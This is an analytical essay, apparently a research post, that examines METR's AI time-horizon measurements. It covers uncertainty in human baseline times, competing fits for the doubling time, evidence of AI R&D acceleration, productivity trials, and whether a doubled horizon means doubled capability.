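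The available comparisons suggest the opposite. The maintainers' advantage was largest on the shortest issues, and the SWE-bench estimates differed most from the contractors' times on the quickest repairs. But both comparisons mainly concern familiarity with a particular program. Expertise in a field may have a different effect, since a specialist can avoid a false lead that someone else would spend half a day on. METR's comparison includes only one long issue, which took a maintainer nearly four hours, and it has no contractor time for that issue.

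METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but its researchers have addressed most of these points elsewhere. In his January note, Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the baseliners. He adds that different conventions for human times could change horizons by a factor of more than 1.25, and that consistency matters most. In the original paper, he and his colleagues had also repeated the analysis using only each task's fastest successful time, and then only its slowest, and found the results largely robust. This is evidence that differences in speed within METR's pool don't have a large effect, though the fastest of three people from that pool may still not be a specialist.

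One of the paper's co-authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, ranked the team's claims by confidence. They were most confident in the roughly exponential trend, followed by the precise doubling time, then the exact horizons, and least confident that any of this applies to real software work.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Witkin also points out that METR's confidence intervals leave out all uncertainty about the human times. Moss makes the same criticism in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, though Moss also had to treat the human times as known because not all the raw data were available.

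In November 2026, ErnestScribbler repeated METR's analysis with this uncertainty included. The reanalysis accounts for the small number of attempts per task, people's failures and the tasks that no human completed, and estimates their effects on the horizons and the doubling time.

| Change to the human times | Result |
|---|---|
| Include their uncertainty | Intervals for horizons become 14% wider |
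| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | Horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction |
| Take failed attempts into account | Horizons become 28 to 47% longer |
| Any of the variations tried | The doubling time changes by less than 10% |

The intervals widen so little because they were already very wide, mostly due to the choice of tasks. The factor of 2.3 is a more serious uncertainty about what a horizon means. It amounts to 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress at 131 days per doubling. If METR had hired people who were all 2.3 times as fast, the same models would have less than half their present horizons on its chart.

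The doubling time is stable because these changes multiply all models' horizons by similar factors. If counting failures lengthened the first GPT-4's horizon by 28% and Opus 4.6's by 47%, the two would be only 0.2 of a doubling further apart, and the average doubling time between them would be less than 3% shorter. A change of under 10% in the doubling time corresponds to an exponent c between roughly 0.9 and 1.1, and would shift the 131-day estimate by at most 13 days.

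This answers much of Witkin's criticism as it applies to the trend, but the reanalysis can only vary what the data contain. ErnestScribbler names one bias it could not test: stronger baseliners may have done the harder tasks. METR tried to match people to suitable tasks and counted only successful attempts, so the people who set the long human times may well be more capable than those who set the short ones.

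If so, the recorded times for long tasks are shorter than they would be if the same people had timed every task, and c is below 1. For example, suppose the people who completed the 12-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who timed the tasks of a few minutes. Using a fixed group of people would then add one doubling between the first GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, and a doubling time of 131 days would become about 116. This correction could partly cancel the one implied by Witkin's argument about specialists, which would lengthen the doubling time.

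One could measure the bias by modeling each timing as the task's length divided by the person's speed. People who did some of the same tasks can be compared directly, and their other tasks link them to the rest of the suite. This requires knowing which person did which task, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to run this test. Even with those records, the test might be inconclusive. The HCAST baseliners attempted only four tasks each on average, so few may have completed both a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one.

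## Is there one doubling time at all?

A doubling time is calculated from the slope of a straight line, so it describes a trend only if the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly over time. If the points curve, least squares still gives a slope, but that slope depends on which years go into the fit.

Suppose that the frontier horizon follows a gentle curve,

log2(h) = a + b·d + c·d²,

where d is the date in years and c is above zero. The pace at any date is b + 2cd doublings per year, which keeps rising. A straight line through evenly spaced points between dates d₁ and d₂ has the slope b + c(d₁ + d₂), which is the pace at the middle of the window. A later starting year moves that middle forward and shortens the doubling time, even though the agents and their horizons are the same.

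### The choice of starting year

METR has published doubling times for three windows on its original suite.

| Models released | Doubling time (TH1) | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 162 to 223 | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 129 to 211 | 4.6-fold |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | none published | 10-fold |

METR counts 17 of the 33 models on this suite as frontier models, and 11 of the 14 on TH1.1. It doesn't say how many fall in each of the later windows. On TH1.1, moving the start of the window from 2023 to 2024 shortens the doubling time from 131 days to 89. Horizons that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold a year.

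The intervals show how the doubling time might change with other tasks, but they don't account for which models companies happened to release or the possibility that the trend is not a straight line. Both matter more in a short window, where each model has more influence on the slope. Starting at 2024 also involves some hindsight, since analysts began to treat that year as a turning point after later models had come out above the old line.

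Estimates of the speed-up range from 40% to 90%, depending on the periods compared and the measure used. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 historically, which makes 2025 around 50% faster than the long-run trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 40% speed-up in METR's horizons starting in October 2024. It also finds a 90% speed-up starting in April 2024 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In METR's table, growth since 2024 is 80% faster than growth since 2019.

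### Counting only record-breaking models

The usual practice, as Epoch AI describes it, is to put a model on the trend only if it beats every earlier release. This favours overestimates. Suppose the record is 100 minutes, and three new models all have a true horizon of 110. METR measures them, in order of release, at 80, 110 and 150 minutes. Only the last two go on the trend, and their geometric mean is 128 minutes, while the geometric mean of all three is about 110 minutes, the true value.

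This bias affects the doubling time only if it changes over the years, because a constant bias would raise the whole line equally. It grows when measurements get noisier, as they did when agents neared the top of METR's suite, and when each record is the best result from a larger number of models. Both changes would make recent growth look somewhat faster than it was.

The timing of releases also affects the fit, because a period with many record-breaking models has more points and so more weight. To check for such effects, Epoch AI repeated its analysis with only the major numbered releases of three developers, and with daily series of the best performance available. Its main conclusions held in every version. But METR's coverage of the frontier has gaps. When it listed the omissions on its measurements page, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3, and it warns against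 treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

### Which curve fits best?

For models from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve, which would level off, because growth showed no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling.

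Epoch AI compared eight curves for the period since 2023. It fitted each one to the models released up to some date, predicted the results of the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. Across the three measures on which it found acceleration, including METR's horizon, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. If this is right, there are two doubling times, and a single line through all the models mixes them. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate.

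Moss reached a similar conclusion in February 2026 in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, using TH1.1 and the item response model that also produced the disputed 80% horizons. In that model, difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. A straight line in ability is therefore exponential growth in the horizon. Moss fitted four shapes for ability over time:

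- a straight line
- a quadratic, which accelerates
- a power law, which can bend either way
- an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling

Moss compared them using a score that estimates how well each model predicts a result left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about 6 points, which Moss considered too small a gap to favour any shape. The predicted probabilities of success were also about equally accurate, but the forecasts are years apart.

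| Shape | Date of a one-month horizon (95% interval) | Date of a 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
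| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

A time horizon must double about 10.6 times to grow from one month to 125 years. Each doubling takes a little over four months on the straight line and an average of 2.4 months on the quadratic. Moss's doubling time of 4.3 months applies only to the straight line, because the doubling time changes from month to month under the other shapes.

A calculation shows why such different curves fit the same points. If the pace rises from 2.2 to 3.4 doublings a year over three years, the doubling time falls from 5.5 months to 3.5. The best straight line through this curve is off by 0.3 doublings at the two ends and 0.15 in the middle. That is an error of at most 23% in the horizon, much smaller than METR's error bars for a single model, which have usually been a factor of two in each direction. But two years after the last point, the curve and the line are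 2.3 doublings apart, a factor of five.

Older data helps little in choosing between the curve shapes. Kwa pointed out to Moss that METR has results back to GPT-2, and guessed that only the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range well. Moss refitted all the shapes to the combined data, and their scores differed by at most about 3 points. The older models put a visible kink in the data that no single smooth curve fits well. Moss's power law did lean towards acceleration, which is evidence against growth slower than exponential.

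### What the models of 2026 added

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR's estimate went from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 12 hours. That is 1.2 doublings, whereas a doubling time of 131 days predicts 0.6 over that period. But the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that this jump is weak evidence of a faster trend.

The later results are more informative, and they make the long-run rate of one doubling every six or seven months look too slow, unless TH2's tasks are much easier than their stated lengths. In January 2026, Cotra calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's own median forecast was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra was a 40-hour week, which is 2.9 doublings above Opus 4.5's. That increase took about a year, so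 the pace was close to one doubling every four months.

These results are also evidence against a slowdown. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that the pace would fall back to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027, once developers had less room to scale up reinforcement learning. One commenter thought the 80% horizons had already returned to their slower trend after o3. The 50% horizons show no such return, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months for TH1.1 and TH2 together.

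Moss's interval for the straight-line doubling time was 3.7 to 5.1 months, so the newer figure is just outside it. Mild acceleration would produce this result, but so would a small mismatch between the two suites. The results from the 2026 models therefore make Moss's S-curve less plausible, but they don't show whether growth is exponential or faster.

### An agent with no finite horizon

The straight line, which represents exponential growth, also cannot describe an agent that can do every task people can do, however long. Its success curve would never fall to 50%, so the agent would have no finite horizon, but an exponential gives a finite horizon on every date. If anyone ever builds such an agent, either the horizon will have grown faster than any exponential beforehand, or it will go abruptly from a finite value to none.

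The forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, allows for faster-than-exponential growth. One reason to expect such growth is that skills carry over from shorter tasks to longer ones. Someone who can plan and run a project of several weeks has most of the skills needed for one of several months, so the step from one month to two may be smaller than the step from one hour to two.

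A simple version has each doubling take r times as long as the one before. If the next doubling takes T months, the first n doublings take

T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) months.

When r is below 1, even infinitely many doublings take only T/(1 − r) months. The table uses T = 4.

| r | First 3 doublings | First 10 doublings | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 12.6 months | 50 months | Never |
| 1 (exponential) | 12 months | 40 months | Never |
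| 0.95 | 11.4 months | 32 months | After 80 months |
| 0.9 | 10.8 months | 26 months | After 40 months |
| 0.8 | 9.8 months | 18 months | After 20 months |

After a year or so, the first four rows differ by less than two months, which is well within the noise. Yet one of them reaches an infinite horizon in a little over three years, and two never do. METR found that an exponential fits better than a hyperbola, but this hardly helps to choose between the rows. In the simplest hyperbola, h = A/(d* − d), the horizon doubles each time the remaining time to the date d* halves, so r is 0.5, which is far more extreme than in any row here. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on some date, but the data barely moved the estimated date from Moss's starting assumption.

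In the January 2026 METR note, Kwa calls the argument for an eventual infinite horizon good, but says there is little data on how growth will speed up. The AI Futures model has a parameter for this, the "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor", and changing it can move the forecast date of the first AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

The argument is sound, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins, and it requires an agent that is better than METR's baseliners. They too failed more often on longer tasks, so an agent that matched them exactly would have a finite horizon. Long before the horizon becomes infinite, there are also too few tasks with a clear human time to measure it. Kwa notes that most jobs lasting months require collaboration, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. It is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon should be able to replace an employee who gets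 regular feedback from a manager, or one who works entirely alone.

An infinite horizon would not necessarily mean that ability had jumped. If tasks stop getting harder for AI beyond some length, an agent whose ability rises by the same amount each year will eventually pass that level of difficulty, and its horizon will then shoot up to infinity.

### Twice as fast, without a zero

Claims such as "progress has sped up twofold" and "the past year brought as much progress as the two before it" avoid some of these problems. They compare differences, so they require the logarithm of the horizon to be only an interval scale of ability.

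The most prominent recent claim of this kind is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can examine only part of the case.

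The public part uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rather than time horizons. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic detects acceleration by fitting one straight line before a chosen model and another after it, then dividing the later slope by the earlier one.

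This ratio of slopes is meaningful even if the scale has no true zero. Replacing every score x with ux + v multiplies both slopes by u, which cancels when we divide them. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous author gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which would make the earlier one about 15. Adding 100 to every score would change neither slope, but it would change the percentage by which scores had grown. METR's estimate does not use such a percentage.

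Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold of the same form. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one condition is that progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Applying this threshold doesn't require a zero either, but someone has to decide which earlier period had the fastest sustained progress.

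METR's estimate requires each AECI point to represent the same gain in ability throughout the range. If points became twice as easy to gain above the scores of late 2025, steady progress would look like a twofold speed-up. METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes the newest scores the hardest to place on the scale. The ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses.

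The ratio also depends on how much of the rise is treated as a one-time jump and how much as faster growth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change in the growth rate afterwards. Mowshowitz thinks unreleased models rule this out, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the points quite well.

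When METR includes all developers, the ratio falls to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. A November 2026 comment in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues instead that OpenAI's models had one speed-up of about twofold in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's had one of similar size in late 2025. On this account, each company sped up only once, so the frontier did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's speed-up was the same gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though with substantial uncertainty. The slopes alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

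If a point of AECI corresponded to a fixed number of doublings, a twofold speed-up in AECI growth would halve the doubling time of Anthropic's horizons. An average over a long period would mostly hide such a change. If the whole frontier had doubled every 4.3 months from March 2023 to October 2025, then twice as fast for a year, the average doubling time since 2023 would fall only to about 3.4 months, or to about 3.9 months with a speed-up of 1.4. The doubling time for TH1.1 and TH2 together, 3.6 months, lies between these values, but the change of tasks alone could also explain why it is shorter than 4.3 months.

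## What has doubled when a time horizon doubles?

When an agent's 50% horizon rises from two hours to four, it can by definition do tasks twice as long. Claims that it also replaces twice as much labour, creates twice as much value, or is twice as capable each need separate evidence.

### The length of the task

Nguyen and Fithian define a time horizon relative to a particular distribution of tasks, so a doubling is also relative to that distribution. On METR's suite, a doubling describes performance on self-contained software tasks, and among the longest tasks it depends on only a few. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of these at least some of the time, and four reliably.

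An extra hour may also mean something different when tasks are very long. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller jobs that several people could do in parallel. Cotra suspects that many larger software projects are collections of tasks lasting a few weeks each. In the extreme case, an agent that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the work. Its horizon might then rise from 80 hours to 800 with little change in the agent. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so that no worker needs to understand the whole project might take two months.

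One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. Suppose a task that takes one person ten hours also takes a team ten hours because the work can't be divided, while a project that takes one person 1,000 hours takes a team 250 hours. The project is then 6.6 doublings longer than the task in one person's time, but 4.6 doublings longer in team time.

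### The labour an agent replaces

A horizon is stated in hours of human labour, but Kwa warns in the January 2026 METR note that doubling it does not double the degree of automation. An agent with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but it will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes longer. If ten interventions of 15 minutes become five of 25 minutes, the time a person spends helping falls only from 150 minutes to 125.

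That is a speed-up of 1.2. In an online discussion, one METR researcher guessed the same speed-up for a doubling of the horizon, on tasks much longer than the horizon. If every doubling had this effect, the amount a person gets done in an hour would double after 3.8 doublings, or about 16 months at 131 days per doubling.

The gain is also limited because coding is only part of the job. In July 2026, METR (2026) published a model of how faster coding raises a researcher's total output:

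U = [s · g^(σ−1) + (1 − s)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here U is the factor by which output rises, s is the share of time the researcher spent coding before AI, and g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as choosing experiments. The table shows U for a researcher who spent half their time coding before AI.

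| Elasticity σ | Coding twice as fast | Coding four times as fast | Gain from the second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1.33 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 (easy substitution) | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tests a range. Output rises less than coding speed in every row, and coding speed is a different measure from the horizon. To connect coding speed to the horizon, Kwa says, researchers would have to measure how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand when they do tasks of a given length with an agent of a given horizon. That would require detailed logs or screen recordings.

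### What METR's productivity studies found

Randomised trials avoid this conversion by timing people with and without AI. METR ran the first from February to June 2025. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, yet the developers took longer with AI than without.

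METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. In its February 2026 update, METR (2026) gives these results:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

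METR considers the second trial only very weak evidence of the size of the improvement. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks for that reason. One developer avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers more selective. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that gained most from AI, so the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured.

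At face value, the factor by which AI multiplied the returning developers' time fell from 1.19 to 0.82, an improvement by a factor of about 1.45. Over the same period, the leading horizon rose from roughly one hour to between two and five hours, or one to just over two doublings. These figures suggest that labour saved grows more slowly than the horizon, as Kwa expects. But the confidence intervals overlap, and because the most promising tasks are missing, the trials can't rule out a much larger effect.

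METR (2026) found a similar result for a later period when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked how much more valuable their work was because of AI, and the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, looking back, and 2 times for March 2026. The reported value thus rose about 1.5-fold, while the longest measured horizon rose about 12-fold in roughly the same year, from about one hour to 12.

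The same workers said that AI made them three times as fast. METR had expected the gain in speed to exceed the gain in value, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise skip. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an afternoon, much faster than before, but the project may hardly need it. Even the answers about value may be too high. In the first trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

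METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. In this pilot study, all participants had the same task, which was to make a model-training script run faster. They were randomly assigned either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. This is a ratio of human hours, the measure required to support a claim about labour. However, it comes from one optimisation task, and Opus 4.6 was already unusually good at such tasks. Repeating the experiment on many jobs, with models of known horizons, would show how much labour a doubling saves.

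### What the work is worth

Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an agent that completes a four-hour task replaces twice the wages of one that completes a two-hour task. Whether the total value of the agent's work doubles with its horizon depends on how much work there is at each task length.

Suppose, to simplify, that an agent takes over all tasks shorter than its horizon and none longer. If people spend the same total number of hours on tasks in each length band (one to two hours, two to four hours, four to eight hours and so on), each doubling of the horizon adds the same amount of work. Value then rises linearly over time while the horizon grows exponentially. If each band instead has the same number of tasks, it contains twice as many hours of work as the band below it, and value roughly doubles with the horizon. We can't learn from METR's suite which case is closer to the truth,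 because METR chose how many tasks of each length to include.

Real agents also produce work that people have to check and use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on a study in which AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180% but their software releases by only 30%. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times, and finds that one cause of this gap is the extra review work that more code creates. Coding productivity rose, but output and employment did not rise to match. After firms adopted agents, code reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

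An agent can also pass automatic tests without doing a job to an employer's satisfaction. METR reports on its measurements page that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, although two of the six had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

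Researchers could also measure value in money. The median respondent in METR's survey would have given up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because answers varied widely and partly because employers, not workers, receive most of the benefit. But researchers could put a price on the improvement without assuming anything about horizons if they asked employers to make such choices with real money after each major release.

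### Lewis's argument about ability

"Twice as capable" is the hardest of the four conclusions to test. Gregory Lewis, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite among the critics of METR's chart, argued in August 2026 that exponential growth in the horizon may reflect linear growth in ability.

Lewis starts from the share of METR's tasks that each model solves. When this share rises by about 6 percentage points, the horizon doubles, so

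h ≈ h₀ · 2^(s/6),

where s is the share in percentage points and h₀ is a constant. A model that improves from 60% to 72% therefore roughly quadruples its horizon. The match is close because all the models attempt the same tasks. A model's total number of passes then contains nearly all the information that METR's logistic fit uses to estimate log h. Plotted against release date, the raw score rises in a straight line until about 2024 and in a steeper one afterwards. The logarithm of the horizon has almost the same shape.

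The exponential is still an empirical finding, because METR had to time people to learn how long its tasks take and could have found a much narrower range. But the same results appear as a straight line on one chart and as an exponential curve on another, so Lewis asks which axis is closer to ability.

The next step concerns people. Lewis suggests that the time someone needs for a task is roughly

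10^(difficulty − ability).

Each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by ten, and each extra unit of ability divides it by ten. Lewis can answer a times-table question much faster than a child who has to work it out, but would need weeks with a textbook to answer an exam question that a mathematics doctoral student could do quickly. In both cases the times differ enormously, but we'd hesitate to say the abilities differ by the same factor.

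A METR researcher who disputed other parts of the argument offered a reason to expect this pattern. A complex task often consists of several simpler ones. Buying groceries, for example, consists of driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. If the simplest task takes a minute and each level of complexity combines three tasks from the level below, the next levels take 3, 9 and 27 minutes, so each one-level increase in complexity triples the time.

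Psychologists who study tests use models with a similar structure. Van der Linden, in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, gives each person a speed and each question a "time intensity". In simplified notation,

log T = b − v + e,

where T is the time a person takes, b is the question's time intensity, v is the person's speed, and e is a random error that follows a normal distribution. The size of the typical error can differ between questions. Because speed is subtracted from the logarithm, it divides the time itself. If a question typically takes 40 minutes at v = 0, it takes 20 minutes at v = log 2, and the faster person halves the typical time on every other question too. Van der Linden used the model to analyse response times on a test from the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, which the US military gives to recruits.

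If equal steps in difficulty multiply human time by equal factors, then the logarithm of human time measures difficulty, and log h measures an agent's ability on the same scale. In that case, a horizon that doubles every 131 days means that ability rises by the same amount every 131 days. The horizon grows exponentially because human time grows exponentially with difficulty.

### From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

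Lewis illustrates the alternative with two successive models. Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. (METR first gave Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes on the same suite. The lower figure probably reflects the error in its calculation that METR (2026) corrected in March.)

Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6's is 426 minutes longer. If ability is proportional to minutes, this one update would be a greater advance than all previous progress in AI, from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the update is 1.3 doublings. There were about 13 doublings between GPT-2's two seconds and Opus 4.5, so the update is about a tenth of the progress since 2019.

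The horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and the step looks smaller at the 80% threshold. Lewis concedes both points, but notes that the step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than everything before it, at both thresholds and with narrower intervals. Whenever a quantity doubles, the gain equals its entire previous value. The example therefore shows what someone has to accept about every doubling if ability is proportional to the horizon, and adds no new evidence about Opus 4.6. Adding a constant to the scale doesn't avoid this, because it leaves all the differences unchanged.

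### Speed is not the same as ability

The psychological models support Lewis's argument less strongly than they first appear to. Time intensity in van der Linden's model is a typical time on a logarithmic scale, so time rises exponentially with it by definition. Time intensity also differs from difficulty, since most adults can add up 200 numbers by hand even though it takes a long time. The argument needs separate evidence that the logarithm of time rises linearly with difficulty, where difficulty means something other than time.

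Researchers have studied for decades how the time a question takes relates to its difficulty. According to *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018), Thissen combined the logarithms of response times with item response theory in 1983, partly to relate a question's time intensity to its difficulty. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) proposes modeling times and answers separately and connecting the two models at a second level. Researchers can then estimate how closely time and difficulty are related on each test.

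The same framework separates people's speed from their ability. *Modeling Nonlinear Conditional Dependence Between Response Time and Accuracy* states the assumption that, once we know someone's speed, their ability doesn't help predict how long they will take. According to *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, someone who took the same test with more concern for accuracy would show higher ability and lower speed. A baseliner who finishes in half the time may therefore be more able, more hurried or more used to that kind of task.

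For AI agents, the better support for a logarithmic scale comes from Nguyen and Fithian, who found that a task's difficulty for AI rises nearly linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans, except between about 2 and 30 minutes. But this doesn't settle which scale to use either, because the odds of success are an equally valid measure of ability, and they grow exponentially along with the horizon.

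### Reasons to take the minutes at face value

Lewis also gives the opposing argument that, because people buy and sell labour by time, minutes are a more natural unit than steps of difficulty for measuring how much work an agent can take over. On this view, "capability" means something like economic usefulness, and exponential growth in the horizon could be real exponential growth in usefulness. The productivity studies are evidence against a simple proportional relation, but they don't support Lewis's straight line over every slower exponential, since a speed-up of 1.2 per doubling would still compound.

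Human time also gives the scale an anchor outside the test. Nguyen and Fithian call this the key idea of METR's chart and compare it with the Lexile Framework, which ties its measure of reading ability to something outside the test. The Epoch Capabilities Index has no such anchor, and GPT-5's score on it went from 2.7 to about 150 when Epoch AI changed the scale. METR can revise its estimate of how long a task takes, but the unit stays fixed. The anchor allows an agent to be compared with a human worker, but it doesn't show that ability is proportional to hours.

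We may judge ability on a logarithmic scale, roughly as we perceive light and sound. A lamp that emits a hundred times as much light doesn't look a hundred times as bright. Perhaps Opus 4.6 was more than twice as capable as Opus 4.5, and we perceived the change as a small step. In that case, the conclusion about the history of AI would be true, though surprising.

Lewis replies that METR proposed the time horizon as an intuitive quantity, so it is fair to test it against intuition. The same scale would also have to apply to people, and it would put a child learning multiplication many factors of ten below a doctoral student in mathematics. An AI could then be a hundred times as capable as the average expert and still fall far short of the best. Lewis asks what horizon an average physicist would have needed to discover general relativity in 1915.

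### What evidence could settle

Lewis and a defender of the literal reading can agree on every pass, failure, horizon and release date, and can make the same forecasts. Going from a horizon of 40 hours to 167 hours takes about two doublings, whether each doubling is a twofold gain in capability or another step of equal size.

Several of the remaining disagreements are about facts. To test claims about difficulty, researchers could have experts rank tasks by difficulty without seeing any timings, or record what share of qualified people succeed at each task, and then check whether the time people take rises exponentially with difficulty measured in either way. To test claims about labour and value, they could measure how many hours people save with agents of different horizons, and survey how much paid work consists of short and long tasks.

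None of this would decide whether "capability" should refer to h, log h or the odds of success. All three give the same ranking of agents and, with the slope held fixed, the same predicted results. Early thermometers posed a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so equal steps on one thermometer weren't quite equal on the other, until thermodynamics provided a scale that didn't depend on the liquid. Measures of AI differ far more, since one rises linearly while another rises exponentially, and no comparable theory exists.

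Lewis still thinks some definitions are better than others. The speed at which a person plays notes, for example, can be measured precisely but is a bad definition of musicianship. But Lewis thinks people who need to make decisions can often replace the question about capability with narrower ones that have their own units. Someone worried about AI and computer security can look at the number of incidents or the price of insurance, and someone worried about jobs can look at unemployment, and there is no dispute about what it means for any of these to double.
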